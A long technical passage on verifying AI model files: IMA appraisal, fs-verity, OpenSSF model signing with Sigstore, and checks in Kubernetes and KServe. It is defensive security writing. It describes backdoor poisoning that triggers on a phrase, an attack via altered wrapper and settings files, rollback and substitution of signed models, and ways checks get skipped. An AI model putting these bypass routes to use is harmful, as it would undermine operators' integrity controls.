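| Altered | Loads; IMA records the new digest | Loads; the log gives `invalid-signature` | Refused; the log gives `invalid-signature` |
| Unsigned | Loads; IMA records the digest | Loads; the log gives `IMA-signature-required` | Refused; the log gives `IMA-signature-required` |
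| Signed by an unaccepted key | Loads; IMA records the digest | Loads; the log gives `invalid-signature` | Refused; the log gives `invalid-signature` |

The log records the same cause for an altered file and for an unaccepted key. Staff can tell them apart by comparing the key identifier in the file's attribute with the keys on the keyring. An altered file may point to an attack, while an unaccepted key may belong to a new supplier whose key nobody has enrolled. If the rule accepted digests, the log would record `invalid-hash` for a mismatch and `missing-hash` for a file without the attribute.

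Log mode resembles measurement in that every file loads. However, the machine makes the comparison itself, so the operator doesn't need a remote verifier with a list of reference values. But an intruder with administrator rights can edit the system log, which the TPM doesn't protect.

In enforce mode, IMA refuses any file it can't check. If a rule matches a file on a filesystem that doesn't support extended attributes, the kernel refuses the file because it has no reference value to read. If the start-up script that loads the public keys is missing, the kernel refuses every signed model on the machine. Both are ordinary configuration errors that an automatic alarm would flag as attacks.

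### Getting signatures onto model files

Red Hat's software packages include an IMA signature for each file, and a package manager plug-in writes it to the file's `security.ima` extended attribute during installation. Model files seldom arrive in such packages. An object store keeps a file's contents and some metadata of its own, so a download creates a new file without the original's extended attributes. By default, tar also leaves them out. Even copying a file within one machine can lose them, so Red Hat's instructions use `cp --preserve=xattr`.

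An enforce-mode rule would therefore refuse an intact model straight after download. One solution is to ship the signatures as ordinary files beside the model and have a program on each machine attach them. Signatures aren't secret, so this doesn't expose the private key. But the program needs `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` to write the attribute, and giving that permission to the storage initialiser would be unwise because it handles untrusted downloads. A separate service on each machine is safer, though the operator has to build and maintain it.

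The service could instead check a signature over the whole model and then write an unsigned digest for each file. This is easier because the publisher doesn't have to produce IMA signatures. It detects disk corruption after the download, but not tampering by an administrator who changes both the file and its digest.

Once the signatures are in place, appraisal also guards against the case Kliukovkin describes, where a container changes a model on a shared volume after the download check. IMA checks the file when the server opens it. If a rule covers writing, IMA also refuses to open an existing signed file for writing. The other container could still delete the file and replace it, but the kernel would then appraise the new file. This protection works only if both containers run on the same machine, under the same kernel.

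### Network storage and direct reads

Appraisal is harder on shared network storage. After a file passes, IMA caches the result and reuses it until the kernel detects a change, which avoids hashing a large model again each time another process opens it. The kernel can't detect changes on FUSE mounts and some other filesystems. According to the Linux kernel's *ima_main.c*, IMA repeats the check each time a file on such a filesystem is opened if an administrator mounted it, but fails every file there if an untrusted user mounted it or a stricter policy setting is on. The strict setting is safer, but it rules out mounting a storage bucket as a folder.

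IMA's handling of remembered results has needed fixes on local disks too. A Linux kernel change dated 4 August 2026 makes IMA discard a file's remembered result as soon as a program asks to truncate the file, so the kernel appraises the file again at the next access.

Operators should also read their policy's exclusions, because if it excludes the filesystem that holds the models, they load unchecked even in enforce mode. openSUSE advises keeping the default exclusions and says they cover remote network filesystems, but its sample policy lists only memory-backed and kernel-generated ones. Weights that a server streams straight into memory also bypass appraisal, as they do measurement.

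A less obvious exemption covers files opened with direct I/O, which reads from the disk without using the kernel's cache. Databases and some model loaders use it for speed. Hashing the file first would cancel much of the gain, so IMA rules can include the condition `permit_directio`. According to the IMA documentation, a rule with this condition neither measures nor appraises a file that a program opens this way. Adding the condition to speed up model loading would remove the check from the model files the rule is meant to protect.

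### A checkpoint still being written

A training job might take several minutes to write a 98-gigabyte checkpoint, and the kernel cannot compute a meaningful digest until the job has finished. If a rule accepts digests and covers writing, the kernel lets the job create the file without a reference value, then stores the digest as the reference value when the job closes the file.

The Linux kernel's code lets a second program open the checkpoint during those minutes too, because the file has already passed as a new file. If the job crashes halfway, the kernel closes the file and stores a digest of the incomplete contents, so the broken checkpoint will pass appraisal. If the machine loses power instead, the file may have no digest, in which case the kernel will refuse it after the restart. The stored digest shows only that the file hasn't changed since it was closed. The training software still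 has to determine whether the checkpoint is complete, for example by writing under a temporary name and renaming the file at the end.

Under a rule that requires signatures, a newly written checkpoint counts as unsigned. When the job restarts after a failure, the kernel won't let it resume from that file until a signer elsewhere has signed the digest and someone has attached the signature. If the rule also covers writing, signing makes the file read-only, which breaks any training set-up that repeatedly overwrites the same checkpoint file. Plain IMA signatures therefore suit finished weights much better than checkpoints that change every few hours.

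### Checking large files block by block

Ordinary appraisal hashes the entire file before the program can read any of it, so the kernel must read all of a 140-gigabyte model even if the process needs only part of the weights. The kernel then relies on the result as long as the file appears unchanged, although it may drop parts of the file from memory and later reread them from disk. A disk with malicious firmware could return different bytes the second time.

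A kernel feature called fs-verity addresses both problems with a hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree. The kernel divides the file into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. A SHA-256 digest takes 32 bytes, so 128 digests fit in one block. The kernel packs the digests into new blocks, hashes those, and continues until a single block is left. The hash of that block is the root hash. A 14-gigabyte weight file gives the following tree:

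| Level | Blocks | Size |
|---|---|---|
| File contents | 3,417,969 | 14 GB |
| First level of hashes | 26,703 | 109 MB |
| Second level | 209 | 0.86 MB |
| Third level | 2 | 8 KB |
| Top block | 1 | 4 KB |

The tree adds about 110 megabytes, or 1/127 of the file's size. To check one block of weights, the kernel hashes it and compares the result with the digest in the first level, then hashes that first-level block and compares the result with the digest in the second level, and so on up to the root. This takes at most five short hashes. When a program reads a file from start to finish, the kernel has already checked the upper blocks for 127 of every 128 blocks of weights, so it hashes only the new data.

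An attacker who changes a block of weights on the disk could also change the tree, but the root hash would then be different. The system therefore still has to check that the root hash is correct. The kernel hashes the root hash together with the file's length and the tree's settings to get the fs-verity digest. It includes the length because a small file containing exactly the tree's top block would have the same root hash as the large file. Retrieving the finished digest is equally fast for a file of any size.

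IMA can appraise this digest in place of an ordinary one. The rule for the models' filesystem would then be:

`appraise func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ fsuuid=6f1d2c3a-8b47-4e0e-9a51-2d7c90b3e4f8 digest_type=verity appraise_type=sigv3`

When the server opens a weight file, the kernel retrieves the fs-verity digest and checks the signature over it. A `sigv3` signature also covers the type of digest, so nobody can pass off a signature over one type as a signature over the other. The kernel then checks each block as it reads it from disk. If an attacker swaps the file for an ordinary one without a hash tree, the rule makes the kernel refuse it. The rule is needed because fs-verity alone doesn't require any file to have a tree.

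The kernel may now find a mismatch halfway through loading. The read then fails or, if the server has mapped the file into memory, the kernel sends the server a signal that normally ends the process. Stopping with half the weights copied is inconvenient, but the server has received only checked bytes. This is also true for pickle files. Python may have run the first instructions by the time a later block fails its check, but those instructions came from blocks that matched the signed digest.

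The tree reduces reading and hashing only from the second start onward. On a cold start, the machine has to download the model. It must then read and hash the whole file to build the tree, because the Linux kernel cannot currently import a ready-made tree supplied with the file. On a warm start, the machine already has the file and the tree. If a 140-gigabyte model is split evenly between two machines, each reads and checks only the 70 gigabytes it needs, instead of first hashing all 140.

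The restrictions of fs-verity suit finished weights. Once a file's hash tree exists, nobody can write to the file, though they can still rename or delete it. Copies and restored backups lose the tree, so each machine has to build its own. fs-verity currently works only on the local filesystems ext4, f2fs and btrfs, which excludes network storage. The kernel also turns direct I/O on these files into ordinary reads, so a loader that depends on direct I/O will lose some speed.

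The fs-verity digest of a file differs from its ordinary SHA-256 digest, so an operator cannot use the digests from a publisher's manifest in these rules. The release process has to calculate the fs-verity digests and sign them separately, but only once per file, because every machine that builds the tree with the same settings will get the same digest.

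## What a model signature covers and what it vouches for

An IMA signature covers one file, but a model works properly only when its files belong together. If an attacker combines the signed tokeniser from one release with the signed weights from another, both files pass appraisal, but the tokeniser encodes the model's input with the wrong table. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) lists such mixing among the drawbacks of signing each file separately. Signing the whole model as a single block would prevent it, but the publisher would have to re-sign and redistribute the whole block even after changing only a two-kilobyte template.

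The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS) avoids both problems by signing a single list of all the files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released the first full version of its signing tool in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out the format that June. Unlike IMA, OMS is not part of the kernel, so a program has to run the check. A model server will load the files regardless unless the operator makes it wait for the result.

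### Four layers in one small file

An OMS signature is a separate file, usually called `model.sig`, that sits beside the model. It has four layers:

| Layer, from the inside out | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Manifest | The path and digest of each file |
| In-toto statement | A label for the kind of claim, and room for further details |
| Signed envelope | The signature |
| Sigstore bundle | The key, certificate or log entry needed to check the signature |

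The manifest covers the weights, configuration, tokeniser, template and anything else in the model's folder. The signing tool can hash a large file in sections so that several processors share the work. Because the manifest includes paths, swapping the names of two files inside the folder makes the check fail, whereas IMA appraisal would not detect the swap. Renaming the folder itself doesn't affect the check.

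In-toto is an open framework for signed statements about how people make and handle software. Each statement has a subject, a predicate (the claim about the subject) and a label for the type of predicate. In OMS, the statement holds the file list and a label that marks it as a model signature. According to Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, the developers plan to later include information such as a model card (a document describing the model) in the predicate.

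The envelope uses the DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope) format and keeps the statement and its signature in one file. The signature covers the statement's exact bytes and a label for the document type, a precaution also used in IMA's `sigv3` signatures.

The outermost layer holds what a checking program needs to verify the signature. But a key in the bundle is no more trustworthy than any other key stored beside the model, so the checking machine must get the expected signer's identity from another source. For a model of a dozen files, all four layers together are a few kilobytes, whether the weights are 14 gigabytes or 140.

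### How a program verifies the model

Suppose an operator has downloaded a signed model. Verification takes four steps:

1. The program confirms that the key, certificate or identity belongs to the signer the operator named.
2. It checks the signature over the statement.
3. It hashes the files on disk and builds a second manifest.
4. It compares the two manifests and reports a failure if a file has changed, gone missing or appeared without being on the signed list.

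The first two steps are quick because the statement is small. If the signer is wrong, the program can stop before hashing any weights. Red Hat demonstrated the last two steps by signing a small IBM model, deleting its configuration file and verifying it again, which produced the error "Signature mismatch".

Harmless differences in the files also make signature verification fail. Model hubs often store large files separately from the rest of a repository, and an incomplete download leaves short pointer files where the weights should be. IBM therefore tells users of its Granite models to download the tensor files before verifying the signature, and to make sure they haven't added, removed or modified anything.

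CoSAI recommends verifying right after the download and, ideally, again just before the model goes into memory. (Kubernetes clusters have their own tools for running the check, which can do so at different points in a deployment.)

### Bare keys, certificates and keyless signing

A bare key is a key pair with no owner's name or expiry date. It is simple to use and works without any outside service. If the private key leaks, an attacker can sign models until the operator removes the matching public key from every machine. Keeping the private key in a hardware device, which the OMS tool supports, makes a leak less likely.

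A certificate adds a name and validity dates to a public key. As with IMA's keys, a chain of signatures leads back to a root certificate that the operator trusts and must obtain safely. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* has users download the company's certificate from its model catalogue service, NGC. The models come from the same service, so fetching the certificate once, confirming it and storing it is safer than having a script fetch it at every deployment.

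Keyless signing, the method the OMS developers recommend, still uses keys, but nobody has to look after them. It relies on Sigstore, an open-source project that runs a free certificate authority and a public log. The steps are as follows:

1. The signer logs in with an existing account, for example at Google, GitHub or Microsoft. An automated job can use an identity from the platform it runs on.
2. The signing tool makes a temporary key pair and sends the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority with proof of the login.
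3. The authority issues a certificate that ties the key to the account and expires soon afterwards. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the validity period as long enough to sign one model.
4. The tool signs the statement and discards the private key.
5. The log records the signature and certificate, and returns a timestamped entry with proof that the entry is in the log.

A program can still verify the model years after the certificate has expired, because it checks that the log's timestamp falls within the certificate's short validity period.

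The log is append-only, meaning its operator can add entries but cannot alter or remove old ones without detection. Like fs-verity, it uses a hash tree. A proof that an entry belongs to the log consists of the neighbouring hashes along the path from that entry to the root. If each node has two branches, the proof for a log of a billion entries needs 30 hashes, one per level, or 960 bytes. The bundle includes this proof, so the checking machine doesn't need to download the log.

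Logging lets the owner of a stolen account discover signatures made with it, though it does not stop the thief from signing. A signature fails verification unless it has an entry in the log, which anyone can read. Red Hat advises signers to monitor the log for their own identity. If nobody does, a malicious signature can go unnoticed for months.

The three methods compare as follows:

| Method | What the checking machine must know | After a theft, the attacker can sign |
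|---|---|---|
| Bare key | The public key | Until the operator removes the key everywhere |
| Certificate | The root certificate and the signer's name | Until the certificate expires or the operator revokes it, if the program checks both |
| Keyless | The identity, the login provider and Sigstore's own root keys | Until the owner recovers the account, with every signature in the public log |

Keyless signing requires the operator to trust the login provider and the certificate authority, either of which could in principle help someone impersonate the signer. The public log also shows who signed something and when, which a company may not want for unreleased models. The tool can use a private Sigstore installation instead, but someone has to run it.

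The signing identity for a GitHub job includes the repository, workflow file and branch, so an operator can accept only signatures from the release process. If the identity is just an employee's email address, an operator who trusts it accepts anything that employee signs.

### Who signs models in 2026

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 and says it is the first major model hub to do so. IBM signs Granite models with a keyless identity from its own login service, but describes the feature as experimental and warns that changes may break existing set-ups.

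OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. This spares developers the work, but it weakens the protection against the hub itself. CoSAI argues that signing removes the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model, which is true if the developer signs before uploading. But if the hub both confirms the identity and produces the signature, an intruder with enough control of the hub could sign an altered model in the developer's name, and the forgery could be detected only through the log.

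Model-signing tools are still at an early stage. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released in October 2025, has "Alpha" status. Red Hat's edition is a technology preview, last updated on 27 April 2026 according to the Python package index, PyPI (2026). In OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast from July, project lead Mihai Maruseac said version 1.2 would come soon. He named NVIDIA and Kaggle as adopters but described automatic checks in PyTorch and other frameworks as something for the future. An operator who relies on signatures today will therefore find them on only some publishers' models and will have to set up its own checks.

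### Origin, history and approval

A valid signature can support three different claims about a model. The first is origin, meaning who released these exact files. The second is history, meaning how someone made the files and from which data and earlier models. The third is approval, meaning someone decided that the model may be used for a particular job, usually because it passed certain tests.

CoSAI sorts signed claims in a similar way. An integrity claim ties a model to a digest, a provenance claim ties it to a process and its inputs, and a property claim ties it to some other attribute, such as a test score. Each has the form "as attested by identity A". The signature proves that A made the claim and that nobody has changed it since, but A may still be wrong or lying. Under CoSAI's approach, operators choose which signers to trust and stop trusting any who turn out to have made a false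 claim.

| Claim | Example | In an OMS signature today? |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Company A released these twelve files | Yes |
| History | Company A made this model by fine-tuning model B on dataset C | No, needs a signed provenance statement |
| Approval | The model scored 96% on a safety test and may answer customers | No, needs a signed test result and a decision by the operator |

A signature alone does not show how a model was made, so Google (2023) turned to SLSA, a framework for recording how software was produced. The signing project has a separate tool that produces SLSA statements for models, but only for jobs that run on GitHub Actions or Google Cloud. In March 2026 OpenSSF started a group on the provenance of models throughout their life, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Celebrates New Members, No-Cost Tooling, and Project Milestones* (2026).

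The operator has to make its own approval decisions, but it can sign them too. For example, it can sign a statement that a model with a certain digest may be used to answer customers until the end of March. Its clusters then need to accept approvals from only one signer, even if the models come from dozens of publishers.

Each OMS file can hold only one predicate. Maruseac told the OpenSSF podcast that a model with a long chain of changes might therefore need tens of files of signatures and statements beside its weights. The developers want version 2 to combine them in a single file. Their first proposal gives each signed statement its own line, but Maruseac pointed out that somebody could delete a line and that some programs would not understand every kind of statement.

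If a rule refuses any model with a failed safety test, an attacker can delete the line that reports the failure, and the model will pass. If the rule instead accepts only models with a passed safety test, deleting lines can only cause a refusal. Policies should therefore require favourable statements and never depend on unfavourable ones.

### Files outside the signed set

A signature does not protect files that its manifest omits. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, August 2026) describes an attack in which a malicious developer takes a well-known model, leaves its weights untouched and uploads it again with an altered wrapper and settings file. The wrapper is the code that prepares the prompt and formats the model's answer. Neither file looks suspicious when a scanner examines it alone, but the two together change what users see.

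Arif and colleagues tested the attack on fifteen models with harmless changes, such as adding a banner to the answer. On the five most recent models, the change appeared in 91% to 100% of answers. When signatures covered the weights but not the wrapper and settings, the rate was still 75% to 82%. The drop is poor evidence that partial signing helps, because checking the weights does not check the altered files, and the paper lists partial signing as failing to block the attack.

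According to the paper, the attack is also "prevented by construction" if a defender signs the entire release, including wrapper and settings, and verifies all of it when the model runs. This assumes that the signer is the defender or someone else the operator trusts. In the attack, the developer is malicious and can sign a complete set of altered files as easily as an honest set. The signature will then be valid but will belong to the wrong identity.

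The paper's useful finding is that people often leave wrappers and settings unsigned because they treat them as text anyone may edit. This gap is more worrying than the mechanism the paper uses to exploit it. Anyone who can alter code on a model server can do much worse than add a banner, and the paper does not claim that hidden conditions in code are new.

To close the gap, the signature must cover the whole folder, the signer must be on the operator's list, and the check must fail if the folder contains a file that the manifest doesn't list. The operator must also limit exceptions. The OMS tool skips Git's own files by default, which is harmless if the server never reads them, but exempting the template because staff edit it often would reopen the gap. If wrapper code is in the server's container image instead of the model's folder, the image must be signed too.

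### An old version put back

Suppose a company releases version 4 of a model because version 3 had a faulty template that let users see other people's instructions. An attacker with write access to the storage bucket puts version 3 back with its original signature. The signature is valid and comes from the expected signer, and every digest matches, so verification succeeds.

The verification instructions from IBM and NVIDIA, the two main adopters, don't confirm that a file is the intended model or version. IBM has users supply the expected identity and the login provider, but no model name or version. NVIDIA signs each version of its models separately, but its instructions check them all against the same certificate. The public log doesn't help either, because version 3 has a genuine entry.

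The strictest option is a digest pin, in which the operator writes the digest of version 4 into the deployment's specification so that no other version will load. CoSAI suggests computing a root hash over the manifest so that one short value represents the whole model, and the tool in Red Hat's preview has a command that prints such a digest. To go back to version 3 deliberately, perhaps because version 4 has a worse fault, the operator must edit the specification, which leaves a record of who made the change.

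Some operators want new versions to load without an edit. They could use the log's timestamp to refuse anything signed before a certain date, or they could require a minimum version number. A version number is useful only if it is part of the signed statement, because an attacker could edit an unsigned one. Maruseac and colleagues list custom annotations as a future feature of OMS, so for now the version number would need a second signed statement.

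A block list of digests, like the kernel's, also helps against versions known to be bad. But an attacker who can stop a machine from receiving updates can keep it using an old list. One defence is to put an expiry date on the signed list and have machines refuse to load models after that date. An outage of the server that distributes the list would then also stop machines from loading models once their list expires.

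### Another model from the same signer

An attacker can also swap in a different model altogether. A publisher may sign a small model, a large one and an experimental one with the same identity, and a rule that checks only the identity accepts all three. If a company signs everything it trains with one key, such a rule also accepts the red team's model.

The number of files that can pass shows how loose such a rule is. Take a company that has signed 40 models, with five releases of each:

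| Condition for loading one particular model | Signed releases that pass |
|---|---|
| The company's identity | 200 |
| A separate identity for each model | 5 |
| A separate identity, and signed no earlier than the fourth release | 2 |
| A digest pin for the current release | 1 |

Separate identities are practical with keyless signing because each model can have its own repository and release job. With bare keys or certificates, the company would have to manage 40 keys. A third option is to sign the model's name and compare it with the name in the deployment's specification, but this again needs a field that the published verification commands don't check.

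A signature is still useful when the operator pins the digest, because the pin determines which bytes can load but doesn't show who published them. An engineer who copies a digest from a lookalike page will pin the wrong model. Verifying the publisher's signature before pinning shows that the digest belongs to a model the publisher released, and the pin then ensures that every server start loads that same model.

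### A faithful signature on a poisoned model

Suppose someone slips bad examples into the training data, so that the finished model behaves normally until a certain phrase appears. The publisher, unaware of this, signs the model as soon as training ends, and the signature verifies correctly on every machine. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

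No signature check can detect this, and stricter rules about origin don't help, because the origin is correct.

An operator can lower the risk by accepting only models whose signed history lists approved datasets, or only models that an independent tester has evaluated and signed. But an approved dataset may itself contain the bad examples, and the tester's evaluation may not include the phrase.

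Signing earlier in the process helps against one variant. Maruseac mentioned cases of interns sabotaging each other's training runs by altering a checkpoint, from which the job then resumed. A signature made when the job saved the checkpoint, and verified before the job resumed, would have exposed the change. (Files that change this often are hard to sign, as are the quantised copies that people make from a finished model.)

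Signed histories may be more useful after somebody discovers the poisoned data. OpenSSF's GUAC tool collects signed statements and traces the connections between them. Maruseac described marking a dataset as unfit and getting a list of every model trained on it, which an operator could turn into a block list. The search would find only models whose makers had signed a statement about their training data, and few models have one yet.

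## Checking at admission or during download in Kubernetes

In a Kubernetes cluster, a program can check a model before the server loads it, either when the cluster accepts the workload or when the model's files arrive on the machine.

Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods. The containers in a pod run on the same machine and can share disk volumes. Some may be init containers, which run one after another and must all succeed before the main containers start. KServe's storage initialiser, which downloads the model, is an init container. When somebody creates a pod, its specification first goes through admission control, where services called webhooks can edit, accept or reject it. An accepted pod then waits for a machine with enough free capacity. The kubelet, an agent on that machine, has the container runtime pull the images and start the containers.

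### Why admission control works for container images

Suppose a pod's specification names the server's image as `registry.example.com/chat-server@sha256:4f1c…`, where the part after the @ sign is a digest. A webhook can look up the signature for that digest and reject the pod if the signature wasn't made with an accepted key. The webhook doesn't need to download the image, because the runtime will later accept only content that matches the digest. Tools such as Kyverno and Sigstore's policy-controller check images at admission.

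The same specification might name the model as `s3://models/chat/current`. KServe passes this address to the storage initialiser as an argument before any of the model is downloaded. The address contains no digest, and image-checking tools don't recognise it as an image.

A webhook could also look up in the store which version "current" refers to, check that version's signature and write its digest into the specification. But as Kliukovkin points out, the download happens later, and the name may refer to something else by then. A pod may wait hours for a free accelerator before the download starts. The digest in the specification helps only if the storage initialiser compares it with the files it receives.

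Reading the whole model during admission isn't practical either. Kubernetes waits at most 30 seconds for a webhook to respond, so the webhook would have to read a 140-gigabyte model at nearly 5 gigabytes per second. Even then, it would have checked its own copy of the files, not the one the pod downloads later.

Admission control is still useful for checking anything visible in the specification. For example, *Announcing KServe v0.18* (Spolti, 2026) lists a change that makes KServe's webhooks block the `PYTHONPATH` setting, which determines where Python looks for code to import. A cluster could also reject any model address outside the company's own bucket, or any pod whose specification lacks an expected digest for its model.

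### Four ways to deliver a model in KServe

Whether admission control can protect a model depends on how the model reaches the pod. Kliukovkin's July 2026 study compares four delivery paths in KServe. Three of them package the model in OCI format, the standard for container images.

| Path | Address begins with | Who pulls the bytes | Can admission bind the reference to the bytes? |
|---|---|---|---|
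| Sidecar image | `oci://` | Container runtime | Yes, if the reference includes a digest |
| Image volume | `oci+native://` | Kubelet, through the container runtime | Yes, if the reference includes a digest |
| Image fetched by the initialiser | `oci+fetch://` | Storage initialiser | No |
| Object storage or model hub | `s3://`, `gs://`, `hf://` | Storage initialiser | No |

A sidecar is an extra container that runs beside the main one. On the first path, the sidecar's image contains the model, and the server reads the files through a shared filesystem. KServe (2024) made this a stable feature in version 0.14. The specification lists the sidecar like any other container, so a policy that checks container images can check it too.

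With an image volume, Kubernetes mounts the image as a read-only volume in the server's container, so the sidecar isn't needed. *KEP-4639*, the Kubernetes proposal for this feature, lists model serving as one use because an image volume lets a team keep a model separate from the program that runs it. KServe has merged support for image volumes, written by Kliukovkin. Image volumes are on by default from Kubernetes 1.35 and stable from 1.36, but they also need a recent container runtime. On an older cluster, KServe displays a notice of what is missing.

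References to image volumes are in a different part of the pod specification from those of ordinary containers, and according to Kliukovkin, current image-checking tools need custom configuration to find them. A cluster that appears to require signed images might therefore check the server's image but accept an unsigned model. Operators can test for this by deploying an unsigned image volume on a test cluster and seeing whether admission control rejects it.

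The third path is for clusters that can't use image volumes. The model is still an OCI image in a registry, but the storage initialiser downloads and unpacks it. The image's address appears in the specification only as an argument to the initialiser, so admission tools cannot connect it to the downloaded bytes. A team that switches from `oci+native://` to `oci+fetch://` would lose its admission check even though the image and registry stay the same. This path was still under review in July 2026.

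The last path, an ordinary download from a bucket or model hub, is the most common.

Moving models into OCI images makes admission control much more useful, but it also changes what the signature proves. The company usually builds the image itself from files that someone else published, so the image's signature shows that the company's packaging job produced it. If that job doesn't verify the publisher's OMS signature first, it can put the company's signature on an altered model.

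### Put the check where the bytes are

The component that makes the decision must either read the bytes itself or rely on another component to check them against a fixed digest. For sidecar images and image volumes, admission control can approve a digest and leave the runtime to enforce it. For the other two paths, only the storage initialiser has access to the files as they arrive, so it must compare them with the digest. Kliukovkin recommends checking at admission if the reference can be verified there, and on the download path otherwise.

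The same rule helps with cases outside the table:

- **Existing volumes.** According to KServe's documentation, a server can mount a persistent volume, which is storage that outlives the pod. If the pod mounts it directly, the initialiser downloads nothing, and a check built into the download never runs. Another program has to read the files from the volume.
- **Cached models.** KServe can download models to selected machines in advance. Spolti describes separate jobs that do this for individual teams. The check has to run in those jobs, or again when a pod uses the cached copy.
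- **Several sources.** A newer KServe setting, `storageUris`, fetches files from more than one location. A base model and its adapter may come from different buckets, and each needs its own expected digest.
- **Adapters added later.** If a running server accepts new adapters, the init containers finished long ago. The server itself has to check each adapter, or accept adapters only from a service that has already done so.

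### The model-validation operator

In Kubernetes, an operator is also a program that manages other workloads. Sigstore's model-validation operator adds a signature check to pods that use models. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduced an early version, and Sigstore's *Model Validation Controller* documents later features. The check works as follows:

1. Someone signs the model and puts it on a volume together with its `model.sig` file.
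2. An administrator creates a `ModelValidation` resource in the pod's namespace (a section of the cluster, often belonging to one team). The resource gives the paths of the model and signature, and the key, certificate or identity that should have signed the model.
3. The team that deploys the server adds a label to the pod with the name of that resource.
4. When the pod is created, the operator's webhook finds the label and adds an init container with access to the model's volume.
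5. The init container verifies the OMS signature against the files on the volume.
6. If verification succeeds, the server starts. If it fails, the init container exits with an error and the pod doesn't start.

The webhook runs at admission, but the check runs later on the machine. In *Evaluate admission controller design for Kubernetes verification of models*, font, a developer on the signing project, calls this an asynchronous check. The cluster accepts a pod with a bad model and only then prevents it from starting, whereas policy-controller rejects a pod with a bad image immediately. The developer suggests a synchronous check for models might need a Go version of the verification library, a service that gives the webhook access to stored models, and models packaged as OCI images. OCI packaging seems the most promising of these, because the webhook could verify a small signed manifest without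 reading the weights.

Kubernetes runs init containers in the order the specification lists them. If one of them downloads the model, it must come before the operator's container, or the volume will be empty when the operator's container runs. Kliukovkin criticises the operator for not taking KServe's addresses or download code into account. But because the operator works independently of KServe, it can check models on persistent volumes, which a check inside KServe's download code would miss.

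The operator has no digest-pin mode, so an older release with a valid signature could pass. However, an administrator can narrow the accepted identity, as in Sigstore's example, which specifies a GitHub workflow at a particular version tag. If each release has its own tag, a signature made for version 3 won't satisfy a rule for version 4. This works only if nobody moves the tag or uses it to sign a second model.

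### How a pod can avoid the operator's check

The webhook ignores pods without the label, and labelling an existing pod has no effect until someone recreates it. An organisation that wants every model checked therefore needs a second admission policy that rejects unlabelled pods in the namespaces where model servers run.

The check can be weakened even on a labelled pod. The `ModelValidation` resource can exclude certain paths from verification or allow files that the signature doesn't cover, and according to Sigstore, annotations on the pod override these settings. A team could reasonably use them to exclude a log folder, but it could also exclude the chat template because somebody edits it every week. Allowing unsigned files is worse, because an attacker could add a Python file beside correctly signed weights. This reopens the gap that Arif and colleagues exploited with altered wrappers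 and settings. The admission policy that requires the label should also reject these annotations unless an administrator has approved them.

Pods can also get through unchecked when the webhook isn't running. If a webhook doesn't respond, Kubernetes rejects the pod or accepts its specification unchanged, depending on whether an administrator has chosen `Fail` or `Ignore`. With `Ignore`, the pod starts without the extra init container that checks the model. Operators can detect this by looking for running pods that have the label but not the init container.

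The documentation calls the project a proof of concept, and Kubernetes doesn't check a `ModelValidation` resource for mistakes when someone creates it. Red Hat nevertheless distributes the operator through its software catalogue, where the image has reached version 1.3.1.

### The proposal to check models inside KServe

In RFC 5789, a request for comments from the KServe community, Kliukovkin proposes building the check into KServe's storage initialiser. KServe already uses the initialiser to decrypt models, so the project has accepted it as a place for security checks.

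A deployment's specification would gain an optional section with an expected digest, a signature rule or both. The initialiser would download the model, verify it and exit before the server could start. The initialiser could hash the files as they arrive, which adds almost nothing to the download time.

A model is a folder of files, so the digest pin would cover the manifest, which lists each file's digest. If someone changes the template, its digest changes and so does the manifest's, and the check against the pin fails even if the weights are unchanged. The check also detects corrupted downloads and names that now refer to another version.

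The proposal uses the existing OMS format for signatures. The rule would specify either the accepted key or the accepted identity and login provider, along with where to find the signature. It would also name the expected model and, where possible, its version, so another model from the same publisher couldn't take its place. How to prevent rollback to an old release is still an open question when the signed statement has no version.

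Clusters without internet access would use keys or certificates, because keyless verification requires access to Sigstore's public services. The proposal leaves open whether the signature on an encrypted model should cover the encrypted files or the decrypted ones. Signing the encrypted files would let KServe reject an altered file before decrypting it, while signing the decrypted files would cover what the server loads.

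The proposal excludes sidecar images and image volumes because admission control can already protect them. Images fetched by the initialiser belong in it, but Kliukovkin postponed them to keep the first version small. If KServe adopted the proposal as written, `oci+fetch://` would therefore have no check at admission or during download at first.

### Enforce mode, warn mode and who may switch

In enforce mode, a failed check makes the initialiser exit with an error, and the server never starts. The check fails closed, so it also blocks the server if the signature is missing, the verifier crashes or the initialiser can't reach the source of trusted keys. This strictness is necessary because an attacker who can replace a model in a bucket can also delete the signature beside it. If a missing signature only produced a warning, deleting it would be the easiest way around the check.

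However, the same attacker can stop new servers from starting by corrupting one file or deleting one signature. Kliukovkin explicitly accepts this drawback. That seems the right choice for most deployments, since the attacker could stop new servers anyway by deleting the weights.

In warn mode, the server starts even if the check fails. KServe reports the result in the deployment's status, as an event, and as a metric. The proposal treats this as a temporary setting for clusters that already have many models. The mode gives no protection, and as with IMA's log mode, staff may learn about a bad file only after the server has loaded it.

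Under the proposal, a platform team sets a default for the whole cluster and can override it for individual namespaces. Only people with cluster-wide permissions may change an override, so a team can't bypass a strict default by quietly moving its own namespace to warn mode. The model-validation operator is weaker on this point because its pod annotations let whoever writes the pod's specification relax the check.

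The digest pin has a similar problem because the expected digest is in the deployment's specification. An engineer who can edit both the model's address and its digest can load any model by changing the digest to match. Kliukovkin leaves protecting the specification to admission control and access permissions. If the platform team also requires a signature from an approved identity, the engineer can load only models signed by that identity. Requiring a second person to review changes to the digest would restrict the engineer further.

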